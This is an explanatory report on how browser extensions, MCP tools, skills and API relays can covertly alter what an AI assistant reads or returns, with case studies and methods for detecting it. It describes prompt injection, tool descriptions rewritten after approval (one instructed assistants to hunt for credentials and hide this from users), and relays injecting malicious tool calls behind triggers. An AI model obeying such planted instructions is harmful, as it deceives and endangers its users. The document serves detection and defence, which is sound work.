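# Detecting covert manipulation of AI assistant outputs by third-party extensions and tools

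## Where third-party software can change an assistant's answer

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, answers requests in ordinary language using a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. People seldom reach the model directly. They type into a web page, which other firms' browser add-ons can alter. Many also connect the assistant to outside search or booking services, and some buy access from a reseller that relays messages to and from the model. The makers of this software are third parties, meaning they are neither the user nor the model's provider. Depending on where it sits, their software can change a summary, reorder a list of sources or steer the assistant towards one service, possibly without the user or the provider noticing. Covert manipulation occurs when a third party makes such a change for its own ends without disclosing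 it to the user.

In an invented example, an office worker at a forty-person firm has to choose a payroll provider. Her firm runs its own chat page, which she opens in a browser, and rents the model behind it. She has installed one extension, which condenses long web pages and long answers into a few lines. The firm has connected three search tools, A, B and C, which come from different makers and can all find and compare business software. One payroll company pays the extension's maker a commission for every new customer, and tool B's maker earns money on each search. Both makers therefore have a motive to manipulate answers, but this isn't evidence that they do, because many honest software makers have the same motives. The worker types, "Which payroll provider suits a firm of our size?"

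### From the keyboard to the model

A browser extension, a small program added to the browser, can change a user's question before it leaves the browser. It does this through a content script, which is code that the browser runs inside the page. The script works on the DOM (Document Object Model), the live, editable representation of the page from which the browser draws the screen. According to Chrome's *Content scripts*, these scripts can read and change details of the page and pass information to the rest of the extension. Mozilla's *Modify a web page* also describes direct access to the page in Firefox.

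The box the office worker types in is usually part of the DOM too, so an extension with access to the page can read or change her prompt. LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes this access and reports working demonstrations against ChatGPT and Gemini. It also names extensions on the Chrome store, such as Prompt Archer and PromptFolder, that edit prompts for apparently legitimate reasons, so the ability to edit prompts is not, alone, evidence of malicious intent. LayerX reports that 99% of enterprise users have at least one extension and 53% have more than ten. The company sells browser security, so these figures warrant caution.

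LayerX stresses that its demonstration extension needed no special permissions, but this is true in a narrower sense than it sounds. Every extension has a manifest, a file that declares what the extension does and which sites its content script runs on. Chrome asks for no separate site permission when the manifest already declares the script, but adding or changing the list of sites triggers a warning. Chrome's *Declare permissions and warn users* gives the wording for access to every site as "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit". The office worker may well have clicked through a similar warning. She could have learned little from it, because a legitimate summariser needs the same access.

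By default, Chrome runs the extension's script in an "isolated world", where the script and the page share the DOM but cannot access each other's variables. The chat page's own code therefore cannot inspect the extension and can at most detect changes to the DOM.

The same access covers whatever else she opens. If she asks the extension to summarize a review of payroll services, the extension controls what the summary includes. It could also delete a paragraph before a browser-based assistant reads the page, or add text that the model reads but the screen does not show (a form of hidden rendering). Search results are web pages too, but Opera's *Content Scripts* says that the browser does not let extensions read or change results from most built-in search engines until the user allows it. The extension cannot alter pages that the assistant's own server fetches, because those never pass through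 her browser. A tester therefore has to know whether the assistant gets pages through the browser or its own server before looking for tampering.

### Tools and skills

A tool is an outside function, such as a search or booking service, that an assistant can call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that outside servers use to offer tools to assistants. Under the MCP specification, each tool comes with a name, a description and a list of the parameters it accepts. The model uses this tool metadata to decide whether to call the tool.

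*MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, sets out the sequence. The client (the program on the user's side, here the firm's chat page) first fetches the list of tools. It then sends the model the office worker's question and the tools' names, descriptions and parameters. The model responds with a request to call one of the tools, say tool B with certain search terms. The client may ask her to approve the call. Tool B's server then runs the search and returns a result. The client calls the model again with this result, and the model writes the answer that appears on her screen.

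Tool B's maker can put text into the model's input twice in this sequence. The model receives B's metadata before it chooses any tool, even if it never calls B. A sentence in B's description can therefore affect how the model uses A and C. Beretta and colleagues point out that clients often hide metadata from the user by default. A blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026) describes risk as a property of the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. Checking each tool separately can miss B's effect on the others.

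The result comes later and supplies the content, so tool B could list paying customers first or leave out a payroll provider. The specification advises clients to validate results before passing them to the model, and it provides for a schema, which formally describes the structure a result should have. A list that omits the cheapest provider can still match the schema. Human approval can also miss manipulation. The specification recommends but does not require that a person be able to refuse any call, and the office worker approves only the use of tool B. She isn't told why the model didn't choose tool A.

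A skill is an installable package that gives an assistant instructions, and sometimes code, for a particular kind of task. In the open format that Agent Skills documents, it is a folder that the assistant loads in stages: the name and description at the start, the full instructions once a task matches, and any other files or scripts as needed. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* adds that the names and descriptions go into the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation, and that the assistant can run a bundled script without loading its code into the text the model reads. A record of the conversation may then show that a script ran and what it returned, but not how it produced that result. A skill for comparing suppliers is meant to tell the assistant which criteria to weigh, and a slanted weighting could look much like an honest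 one.

### The way back to the screen

Suppose the firm buys its model access through a relay, a service between the user's software and the model provider that can read and change traffic in both directions. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why encryption does not prevent this. Encryption protects the connections from client to relay and from relay to provider separately, and the relay decrypts the request in between. It can then change instructions, pick a different model or edit the reply. The client sees the reply but usually not what the relay sent to the provider. If several intermediaries handle a request, the reply may reveal a problem without revealing which of them caused it.

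A relay can alter more than an extension or a tool can. Every call to the model carries the question and the tool metadata, and the second call also carries the tool's result. A relay can change all of these on their way to the model, and the answer on its way back. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) studies silent changes to replies in transit.

How often this happens is uncertain. Wu and colleagues sent ordinary coding and set-up requests to 20 relays and confirmed no injected content in the 3,332 replies they screened, though in their first round four relays returned tool calls that the request had forbidden. But *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey of 428 routers (another name for relays), nine of which injected malicious tool calls. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues used harmless, self-contained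 requests, which they acknowledge may not trigger an attack that depends on tools, passwords or a longer conversation.

The last place the answer can be changed is on the screen. The chat page writes the answer into the DOM, where the extension can edit it. If the office worker later complains to the provider, the provider's records will show the original answer, with nothing wrong in it.

### What counts as covert manipulation

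Covert manipulation is a change to what an assistant reads, chooses or shows that a third party makes through its software, for its own ends and without telling the user. A provider altering its own model does not count, because no third party is involved. Nor does a programming error that makes a summariser drop the last paragraph of every page, because that change, though undisclosed, serves nobody. Purpose is the hardest of these conditions to establish from outside, and a tester will mostly have to infer it from whom the changes favour.

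The part of the definition about disclosure draws partly on philosophy. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the person is not aware of and could not easily notice by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. This excludes open persuasion, which offers reasons a person can weigh. The paper also requires that the influence exploit some weakness in how the person decides. The definition here omits that condition because it is hard to check in software, and because a reordered list of payroll providers can influence a user's choice whether or not anyone had a particular weakness in mind. Some philosophers also count open guilt-tripping as manipulation. They may be right, but people can notice it without a detection test.

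Instructions planted on a stranger's web page are one of several related problems that need different remedies from manipulation by an extension or tool. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* calls this prompt injection, in which an attacker embeds instructions in content that the model is likely to process, and lists malicious MCP servers and misleading interface elements separately. Models cannot reliably tell such instructions from the user's own, so the effect on an answer can be the same as that of a manipulative extension. But the attacker controls a web page rather than software the user installed, so removing an extension will not get rid of the instructions. A search tool is manipulating the answer if its maker planted the text, but not if it merely passes on a page that someone else poisoned.

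Stealing conversations is a separate problem from changing answers. Much of what LayerX demonstrated was theft. An extension questioned ChatGPT in a background tab, sent the replies elsewhere and deleted the chat. Wu and colleagues note that a relay can also store every conversation while returning correct answers. Comparing answers will not reveal this.

The model's own errors and biases also produce slanted answers, but these appear in a clean reference too, which is the same assistant given the same task without the suspected component. Clearly labeled advertising is not covert. Users also ask for many changes, such as translation, which rewrites every word on a page. A relay may legitimately convert one message format into another, reuse a stored reply, or switch to a substitute model that the customer has accepted.

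### Two hard cases

A shopping extension adds affiliate links, which pay its maker a commission when the user buys. The maker discloses this in the extension's terms but not in the answer on the screen. If the assistant recommends the same shops in the same order and only the tracking code in the links differs, the user's choice is unaffected and the case is borderline under the definition. If the extension moved a paying shop up the list, the case meets the definition. The maker's best argument is that the user could have found the terms by looking for them. But terms that only mention commissions don't tell her that they changed the order of her list, so the influence is still hidden by the test that Susser and colleagues propose. If the terms said explicitly that paying shops come first, it would be a closer call, and a tester would do better to report the wording and where it appears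 than to force a verdict.

The other case is a tool whose maker has written a persuasive description. Every description is meant to influence the model's choice, so influence alone cannot be the offence. The large platforms have quite strict rules. OpenAI forbids descriptions that favour or disparage other plugins or try to make the model select their own tool over a rival's, and it advises against words such as "best" and "official". It also bars metadata that conceal behaviour. Anthropic rejects descriptions that interfere with calls to other tools, contain hidden instructions or promote products, and it asks for narrow, unambiguous language in both MCP servers and skills.

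A tool description can break a platform's rule without being covert manipulation. If tool B's description truthfully boasts of fast and thorough results, and anyone can open and read it, it is salesmanship. It becomes manipulation when the text steers the model on grounds that are false or that the user cannot see, as in "prefer this tool for security reasons", which Beretta and colleagues give as an example of a misleading description. A truthful boast is harder to classify when the client hides descriptions altogether, because the maker has concealed nothing but the user still cannot read it. It seems fairer to blame the client for that. Either way, it is worth measuring the effect on tool B's selection share, the fraction of comparable requests in which the assistant picks it.

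For each point on the route, the table covers the three things a manipulator might want to change. The last column assumes ordinary logs and no special monitoring.

| Point on the route | Who can intervene | Summary | Source ranking | Tool choice | Who could observe the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed prompt | Extension, relay | Extra instruction to praise or omit a provider | Extra preference for certain sites | Extra request for a given tool | The user, if the chat history shows the text as sent; after a relay's edit, only the model provider, which lacks the original |
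| Pages and search results open in the browser | Extension | Altered or hidden text goes into the summary | Results change order on the page | Indirect, through planted text | The user, by opening the same page in a clean browser; hidden text needs a look at the DOM |
| Tool metadata and skills | Maker of the tool or skill, relay | Instructions on how to word answers | Instructions on which sources to favour | Claims or orders that favour one tool | Whoever runs the client, from the tool list and skill files; the user only if the client shows them; a relay's edits reach only the model provider |
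| Tool result | Tool maker, relay | False or missing facts | Reordered or missing entries | Text that urges another call to the same tool | Whoever runs the client, from logged results, though not what the server left out; a relay's edits reach only the model provider |
| Response in transit | Relay | Rewritten answer | Reordered or replaced sources | Altered or added tool call | Nobody alone: the model provider holds the original and the client holds the altered copy |
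| Text on the screen | Extension | Reworded or shortened answer | Reordered citations, swapped links | None, since the call is over | Whoever runs the client, by comparing its stored answer with the user's screen |

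## How a trusted component changes after it is approved

When the office worker installed her summariser, she approved the version that existed that day. Her firm did the same when someone read tool B's description and connected it. Either component can later behave differently without a new request for approval. This is a post-approval change, often called a rug pull when it involves an MCP tool. It can happen because the maker releases an update, sells the product or loses control of an account. It can also happen without a new release, if the component gets its behaviour from a server or depends on a package (a reusable bundle of code) that changes.

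Most documented cases ended in stolen data rather than altered answers. These cases are still relevant because someone who can add code that copies an answer can often add code that edits one.

### Automatic updates

Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically. An extension that can already read and change every site can gain new functions in an update without asking for wider access, so the user sees no new warning.

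The largest case is Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension that routes browsing through other servers. It had more than six million Chrome users and a Featured badge, which Google awards after a review. Its maker released version 5.5.0 on 9 July 2025. According to the security firm Koi, this version collected AI conversations by default, while earlier versions had no code for doing so. When the user opened ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or another targeted assistant, the extension inserted a script into the page. Chrome's isolated world did not restrict this script because it ran as part of the page. The script replaced the browser functions that the page uses to send and receive data, so every prompt and reply passed through the extension's code first.

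The extension then sent the conversations to its maker's servers, whether or not the VPN was on. Users could stop this only by uninstalling the extension. Koi found the same code in seven other listings from the same publisher, and the eight together had just over eight million users. The maker disclosed in its privacy policy that it collected prompts and replies and passed prompts on for marketing analytics, and its consent screen mentioned AI chats as part of a protective feature. But anyone who had installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the updated screen.

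Koi describes only copying. The script could probably have edited replies too, since it received each one before the browser displayed it.

Some makers release a harmless version first. In January 2026, Google removed "AI Sidebar with DeepSeek AI", an extension with more than 300,000 reported installs, from its store for stealing conversations. Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026) traces what happened after it returned. Version 1.7.2.0, released from 20 to 31 July, was clean. Version 1.7.3.0 added 21 lines to an otherwise identical build. The new code opens an affiliate link in a foreground tab whenever the extension updates, and again when the user removes it. According to a comment in the code, the link should not open on installation. Netskope's explanation is that each user installs the extension once, whereas the maker can release as many updates as it likes.

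An insertion of 21 lines is easy to spot when someone compares the two versions, but much harder to spot if the rest of the code has changed too. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) reports that versions 0.0.1 and 0.0.2 of "DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant", an impostor with about 350 installs, were harmless, but that version 3.0.1 contacted a malicious server. The maker had also scrambled the 8,000-line background script again, which buried the important change among thousands of meaningless ones.

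### Sales and stolen accounts

The browser installs updates from whoever controls the extension's store listing, and that control can change hands. QuickLens, a Chrome extension for searching with Google Lens, had about 7,000 users and had held a Featured badge, according to TechRepublic's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets*. Cyberwarzone's *Chrome extensions turned malicious after ownership transfer* reports that QuickLens went on sale on 11 October 2025, a new owner took over on 1 February 2026, and a malicious update followed on 17 February.

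The updated QuickLens extension kept its original functions, so users had little reason to suspect anything. But the update removed security headers, the instructions a website sends to limit what other code can do with its pages. Every five minutes, the extension also checked an outside server for new code, which then ran on every page the user loaded. The attackers used this access to steal cryptocurrency wallet data and to mount ClickFix attacks, which show a fake error or update message to persuade the user to run a harmful command. Annex Security, which investigated QuickLens, told The Hacker News (2026) that the basic weakness of extensions is that a reviewed product can pass to a new owner, who can then reach every existing user.

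Attackers can also change an extension by stealing its publisher's account. Cyberhaven sells software, including a Chrome extension, that stops employees from leaking company data. On 24 December 2024, an attacker used a phishing email to trick a Cyberhaven employee into giving away access to the company's Chrome store account. Cyberhaven reported that the attacker then used the account to publish a malicious version of the extension, 24.10.4. The malicious code was active for a little over 25 hours, from 1:32 UTC on 25 December to 2:50 UTC on 26 December, according to TechRadar's *Google Chrome extensions targeted by hackers to steal user passwords*.

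Cyberhaven was one victim of a wider campaign. Its *Final analysis* (2025) cites an investigation by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which identified more than 30 other extensions as potentially compromised, with over 2.6 million users between them. In Cyberhaven's case the attackers appear to have targeted Facebook account information, but on 0.0002% of affected machines the company later found a different configuration file that listed ChatGPT's web addresses. Cyberhaven's *Additional data recently discovered via telemetry gathered by our 24.10.6 extension* (2025) reports that the malicious code could not send any data while using this file. The company's working theory is that the file came by accident from another extension in the campaign that did target ChatGPT. If so, the attackers could target a different website with much the same code by changing one downloaded file.

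### Behaviour loaded from a remote server

Chrome's current rules for extensions, known as Manifest V3, require all of an extension's code to be in the package that Google reviews, so an extension may not fetch and run code from elsewhere. But it can still display a web page from its maker's server inside a frame, and the maker can change that page at any time.

*AiFrame*, a LayerX report by Kahllon, describes 30 extensions (its table lists 32) that worked this way and had more than 260,000 users. They posed as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and other assistants, and the store had given several of them a Featured badge. The interface of the one Kahllon analysed in detail was a full-screen frame loaded from the operator's domain. When the frame sent a command, the extension extracted the readable text of the page the user had open and passed it back. Fifteen of the extensions also read email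 text in Gmail, and sent it to the operator's servers when the user asked for a summary or a suggested reply.

The operator could change the interface and its logic without submitting anything to the Chrome store, so a reviewer could not have determined from the package how the assistant would word or rank its answers a week later. Kahllon doesn't report that the operator altered any answers.

After Google removed one of the campaign's extensions from its store on 6 February 2025, the operator uploaded an identical copy under a new name on 20 February. DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* describes later extensions with ties to the same operation, including one that appeared to work normally but already had the permissions and connections it would need for a malicious update. Two related extensions inserted the attacker's content into every web page through hidden frames and put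 up fake paywalls for free services.

A remote server can also intercept the question on its way to a genuine assistant. Seetharam and colleagues tested an impostor called "Perplexity search", which changed the browser's search settings so that prompts typed in the address bar went first to the attacker's server. The server recorded the prompt and forwarded the browser to the real Perplexity site, where the user got the expected answer. The researchers only observed the server recording prompts, but a server that writes the forwarding address could also change the question in it.

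### Tool definitions that change

An MCP client may fetch a server's list of tools more than once. The server can announce that its list has changed, and a compatible client then loads the new descriptions. A week after the firm approves tool B, the model may therefore receive different text from what the reviewer read. Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated this in April 2025 with a tool that looked harmless until its description changed. The new description made the model send the user's chat history to an attacker through a trusted WhatsApp connection.

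*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) documents a campaign outside the laboratory. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, found an MCP server called productivity-suite with two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. The server counted each client's tool calls. After the third call, it began to return different metadata containing instructions for the assistant to look for passwords and access keys on the user's computer and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who made only one or two calls would have received the harmless descriptions.

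The attacker tried to get the server into other people's software through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code project. A single GitHub account submitted 23 of them within 74 minutes on 10 August 2026. Seventeen added the remote server to a project's settings, four pointed to a hidden file on the user's own machine, and two proposed directory entries. When Pillar reviewed them, 19 were closed, four were still open and GitHub recorded none as merged. Fogel reports no victims, so Deadbugz is evidence only that someone attempted the attack.

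It differs from a typical rug pull in that the malicious text was in the server's public source code before the first call, and only the server's output changed. Someone who read the code could have found the text from the start, whereas comparing fingerprints of the tool definitions would have revealed it only after the third call.

### Packages underneath

Few programs contain only their makers' own code, so an approved tool can change when one of its packages does, even if its makers haven't touched it for months. Fogel describes postmark-mcp, a counterfeit email package that gained users in 2025 before an update made it secretly copy their outgoing messages.

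In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, open-source software that many teams use to run their own relay. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the compromise to dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under a name that an installer expects to find elsewhere. The malicious code had access to every request and response that the affected systems handled. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) points to other reporting that blames a stolen publishing credential. If that is right, the LiteLLM compromise resembles the Cyberhaven case more than a problem with an underlying package. Either way, a firm that hosts its own relay to avoid trusting a reseller still depends on the people who publish the relay's code.

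A malicious package can also connect an unapproved tool to an AI assistant. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) describes packages from February 2026 with names that closely resembled those of popular ones. They stole credentials, installed a malicious MCP server, and registered it with AI coding assistants on the same computer.

### The survey of 428 relays

A relay's operator can change its behaviour at any time. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 428 routers in *Your Agent Is Mine* and found that nine injected malicious tool calls. They bought access to 28 of the routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected the other 400, which were free, from public communities.

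Crosley, who worked from the paper's full text, describes how the researchers tested the routers. They opened an account with each router and used it to run a coding agent, an assistant that can execute commands, on an isolated test machine. The agent ran ordinary commands, installed packages and edited files to complete tasks randomly selected from the researchers' own set and from TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line exercises. The researchers executed every tool call the routers returned and monitored the machine for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate analysis agent then classified each suspicious run as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

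A router counted as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or package under an attacker's control. One of the 28 paid routers (3.6%) and eight of the 400 free ones (2%) did this. One case among the paid routers is far too few to tell whether paying customers face a higher or lower risk.

The researchers also sent credentials for Amazon's cloud service through the routers as bait. Seventeen free routers later used at least one of them, and in another test, a router emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50. These routers may include some of the nine, so adding the counts together could count some routers twice.

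Two of the nine used triggers to hide their behaviour. One started injecting code only after 50 requests, and the other only when the agent was running commands without asking for permission and the project used the Rust or Go programming language. According to the paper, other routers may have had triggers that the tests never met, so nine is a minimum for this sample.

The sample comes from the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source templates dominated the free ones, and the survey excluded services for large companies. The overall rate of about 2% is therefore weak evidence about a relay that the office worker's firm might buy under contract.

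Liu and colleagues also showed that the route behind a relay can change. They set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other operators began sending their own customers' traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens (the small units of text that models process) and exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking. Customers choose only the first relay and normally can't see the others, so a relay that was safe when they approved it may later pass all their traffic to an unknown operator.

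### Theft, altered content and altered choice

The table groups the main cases by how the people behind them used their access. "Altered content" includes changes to what the assistant reads, what it returns, or what appears on the screen. "Altered choice" means steering the user or the assistant towards an option.

| Case | Route | Date | Reach | What it did | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven 24.10.4 | Stolen store account | December 2024 | Over 2.6 million users across 30 or more other extensions in the campaign | Targeted Facebook account information | Theft |
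| Urban VPN Proxy 5.5.0 | Automatic update | July 2025 | Over 8 million users across eight listings | Copied prompts and replies | Theft |
| postmark-mcp | Package update | 2025 | Unknown | Copied outgoing email | Theft |
| AiFrame | Remote server | Reported February 2026 | Over 260,000 users | Collected page and email text | Theft |
| Later AiFrame extensions | Remote server | 2026 | Unknown | Inserted content and fake paywalls | Altered content |
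| QuickLens | Sale | February 2026 | About 7,000 users | Showed fake messages and stole wallet data | Altered content, theft |
| AI Sidebar with DeepSeek AI 1.7.3.0 | Automatic update | July–August 2026 | Hundreds of new users a day | Opened affiliate links | Altered choice |
| Deadbugz | Changed tool definition | August 2026 | 23 pull requests, none merged | Told the assistant to find credentials and hide it | Altered content, attempted theft |
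| Nine routers | Relay, two with known triggers | Reported April 2026 | 9 of 428 tested | Rewrote tool calls | Altered content |
| Seventeen routers | Relay | Reported April 2026 | 17 of 428 tested | Used planted credentials | Theft |

None of these investigations found an extension in real use that altered an assistant's answers. They cover a small part of a store with as many as 180,000 extensions, so a case may well exist elsewhere. The nine routers did change what an assistant returned, but they rewrote commands rather than summaries or recommendations.

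Cruder ways of steering people for money are well documented. Seetharam and colleagues describe "Photoroom AI Photo Editor", an extension that showed a false error message after installation and a button to download the Opera GX browser. Its maker stood to earn a commission on each download, and the extension belonged to a group of at least 68 similar ones. The DeepSeek sidebar comes a little closer to manipulating an assistant. Netskope reports, with little explanation, that the sidebar's new version suppresses a redirection of DeepSeek users to ChatGPT. That may affect which assistant someone uses, but not what either assistant tells them.

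Altered answers may be absent from the record because they are rare. Copied conversations have an obvious commercial value, and affiliate links can earn commissions without changing an answer. Editing answers takes more work, because the extension has to recognise a question worth manipulating, produce a plausible change and keep working when the chat page's design changes. Editing also leaves a discrepancy, since a user who opens the same conversation on a phone without the extension will see the original answer.

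But most of these investigations could easily have missed a subtle change. Koi searched for extensions that could read conversations and send them elsewhere. Seetharam and colleagues looked for unauthorised changes to web pages, but their examples are adverts, phishing forms, keyloggers and cryptocurrency miners. An extension could move one payroll provider up a list without contacting a suspicious server or sending any data out. Liu and colleagues' definition of code injection would not have covered a router that praised one supplier in an otherwise normal reply. Wu and colleagues screened the replies themselves, but their coding and set-up requests gave a relay little opportunity to promote a product.

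Crude changes, such as an advert in the middle of an answer, are probably rare, because some users would notice and complain. For small changes, poor detection seems at least as likely as rarity to explain the lack of known cases. Comparing the original and displayed answers across a large sample of extensions could test this, but none of these investigations did so.

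## Inspecting the component and its updates

The most direct way to look for manipulation is to examine the software that could be doing it. If the office worker suspects her summariser, or her firm suspects tool B, a tester can check what the component has access to, read its code and watch it run. This can expose manipulation that hasn't started yet, such as code that waits for a certain date. Inspection works much less well when the maker's server controls what the component does, because the tester cannot see inside the server.

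### Listing and saving what is installed

Because the suspected component may not be the one responsible, the tester first lists every extension in the office worker's browser, every MCP server and skill connected to the firm's chat page, and the address where that page sends its model requests. An unfamiliar address may belong to a relay.

Each extension's manifest lists its permissions and the sites it can reach. Access to the chat page matters most, because an extension needs it to edit the answer there. Access to other sites matters if the assistant reads pages through the browser. The tester should also look for `chrome_settings_overrides`, a setting that lets an extension change the browser's search provider. The fake "Perplexity search" extension relied on this setting, but Seetharam and colleagues point out that Perplexity's official extension also uses it, to add its service to the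 address bar. A permission review can therefore reduce the number of extensions to investigate, but it rarely establishes whether a particular one is malicious.

Next, the tester should copy the installed package from the affected computer before an automatic update replaces it, and record the version number and date. The extension's ID doesn't identify the version, because it stays the same across updates. If nobody kept the older versions, an archive may have them. Seetharam and colleagues got theirs from Chrome-Stats, a service that tracks the Chrome store.

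For an MCP server that runs on the firm's own machines, the tester should also save the command that starts it. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) warns that some start commands include an option to fetch the latest package at every launch. The firm could then run a different version from the one the tester approved. Naming an exact version in the command prevents this.

If a component runs on a remote server, the tester has no package to save, but can save the server's tool definitions and the results it returns. The tester can also ask the maker for the code, but cannot confirm from outside that the server runs that code.

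### Comparing versions and reading the code

Comparing an update with the previous version is usually quicker than reading the whole program. It makes sense to start with the manifest, where a new site or permission is easy to see, then list the web addresses in both versions to find new ones, and then compare the code line by line.

This order helps when the maker has scrambled the code. Seetharam and colleagues found a readable block of settings in the DeepSeek impostor's scrambled update, and it contained the malicious server's address. A search for new addresses would probably have found that address without anyone having to understand the rest of the code. The block also had a setting for a startup delay, which is a good reason to leave an extension running for a while during a test.

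Static analysis means reading code without running it. A tester checking for manipulation looks for code that locates the answer on the chat page and replaces text in it, or that adds words to the prompt. The names of particular companies are also suspicious in a summariser, which has no obvious need for them. The main advantage of static analysis is that it covers code a test run might never reach, such as a trigger that makes the summariser change answers only after 1 January or only for users in one country.

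Static analysis can't detect manipulation that happens on a server. Many summarisers send text to their maker's server and display whatever comes back. Their code is the same whether the server writes an honest summary or leaves out the cheapest payroll provider. Chrome's ban on remotely hosted code doesn't cover these summaries, because they are data rather than code. Inspecting the code therefore shows that the maker could slant a summary, but not whether it does.

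*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, recommends running MCP servers locally where possible and putting them through an organisation's strictest code audit. With a local copy, the tester can read the code and the firm can decide when to update. This solves only part of the problem for a search tool, which may still get its results from the maker's database.

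Skills need a different kind of reading because much of what matters in them is ordinary prose. Beretta and colleagues describe instructions written in characters that a model can interpret but a person can't see, and encoded instructions that the model is told to decode. The tester should open skill files and tool descriptions in an editor that displays unusual characters.

### Running it in isolation

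Dynamic analysis means running the component and recording what it does. For the summariser, the tester sets up a fresh browser on a virtual machine, with a test account, no real data and no other extensions. The tester then opens the same saved conversation with and without the extension and compares the text in the DOM. A saved conversation is better than a new question because the model may word each new answer differently. The tester needs the run without the extension because the chat page constantly changes its own DOM as it loads.

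The tester also records network traffic from the whole browser. An extension's background script can send its own requests, so a record of the chat page's traffic alone could miss them.

Seetharam and colleagues used both methods on Supersonic AI, an email assistant with 26 users and a five-star rating. They found in the code that its "Generate reply" button sent the entire email thread to the maker's server. Network logs confirmed this and showed that the extension also sent the content of an email the user had only opened. In the test, that email contained a LinkedIn verification code.

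They classify this as data theft, but the logs prove only that the email left the browser. An assistant that summarises emails automatically has to send them somewhere before the user clicks anything. Whether sending the email was malicious depends on what the maker told users and did with the text, which network logs cannot show.

A test run shows only what happens under its own conditions. The tester should therefore vary the date, the topic and the number of requests, using any triggers found in the code as a guide. The test should include questions whose answers could earn the maker money, such as the one about payroll providers. Some runs should also use an ordinary account and internet connection, because a server that recognises a test machine can return clean results.

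Running an unknown MCP server on an ordinary work computer is risky, even if only to scan it. Some scanners have to start the server first, and according to *When MCP Servers Attack*, any malicious startup code will run before the scan finishes.

### The 29 AI-themed extensions

The work by Seetharam and colleagues is also a test of this procedure on a large scale. They collected 5,551 Chrome extensions released between 1 January and 15 September 2025 with AI-related words in their names or descriptions. To find candidates, they combined several kinds of evidence:

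- details of the listing, such as the author's history, the extension's age and signs of fake reviews
- features of the code, such as scrambling, powerful browser functions and attempts to load code from elsewhere
- behaviour in test runs, such as contact with newly registered domains, changes to web pages and redirections

People then reviewed the candidates and found 154 malicious extensions that nobody had reported before. The researchers added 187 from earlier public reports, for a total of 341, and analysed in depth 29 that had a generative AI theme.

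The paper is inconsistent about where those 29 came from. Its abstract counts them among all 341 extensions, while a later passage counts them among the 154 new ones. Its list has 30 entries, 18 of them attributed to earlier public reports. This doesn't affect the discovery of 154 new malicious extensions, but it would be wrong to credit the method with finding all 29.

The extensions stole data or redirected users for profit. Some read emails or other text directly from the page. Others imitated a well-known assistant and gave genuine answers while contacting a malicious server in the background, or captured prompts by changing the browser's search settings. The redirections earned commissions or led users to unwanted software.

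All the newly found extensions had been available in Google's store despite its review. Supersonic AI was still there when the researchers wrote their paper, and only one of the 97 security services whose verdicts VirusTotal collects had flagged its server. "Manus AI | Free AI Assistant", from the same campaign as the DeepSeek impostor, stayed in the store for about three months. The researchers don't estimate how many malicious extensions their method missed, so their count of 154 out of 5,551, or just under 3%, is a minimum.

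### Fingerprinting an MCP tool

An approval covers only what the tester examined, so someone has to keep checking afterwards. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a three-day churn rate of 41.6% among internet-facing MCP servers and warns that its findings about particular servers may no longer hold by the time they are read.

For MCP tools, a fingerprint makes repeated checks cheap. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* sets out the method:

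1. Take the tool's name, description and parameter schema, and put them in a standard form.
2. Apply a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, and in practice any edit gives a different one.
3. Store the hash, with the full text, when someone approves the tool.
4. Repeat the first two steps every time the client fetches the list of tools, and compare the result with the stored hash.
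5. If they differ, withhold the tool from the model until someone has read the change and approved it.

The standard form prevents false alarms when a server sends the same schema with its fields in a different order or with different spacing, which JSON, the format MCP uses, allows. Sorting the fields and removing the optional spaces makes the two versions identical. Each tool needs its own hash, because a single hash for the whole list would change whenever a tool was added. The standard form must preserve the description's exact text, including any invisible characters, because removing them before hashing would hide the kind of edit that Beretta and colleagues warn about.

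Suppose the firm approves tool B with the description "This tool can be used to compare business software." A week later its maker changes "can" to "must", which might lead the model to choose B more often. The definition's hash no longer matches, so the client withholds the tool. Now suppose the maker leaves the definition unchanged but moves paying customers to the top of the search results. The hash still matches, so the model receives the slanted list without any warning.

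| | Description | Search results | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | "This tool can be used to compare business software." | Most relevant first | Stored |
| One-word edit | "This tool must be used to compare business software." | Most relevant first | Different: fresh approval needed |
| Changed results | "This tool can be used to compare business software." | Paying customers first | Same: change missed |

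The model may not catch the changed results either. *When MCP Servers Attack* tested a server that returned manipulated results against ten pairings of an assistant program and a model available in 2025, testing each pairing 15 times. The attack succeeded in every trial because the programs passed the results to the model unfiltered and the models relayed them to the user. The experiment used only one server, so it doesn't give a general success rate for such attacks, but it suggests that those programs didn't check the results.

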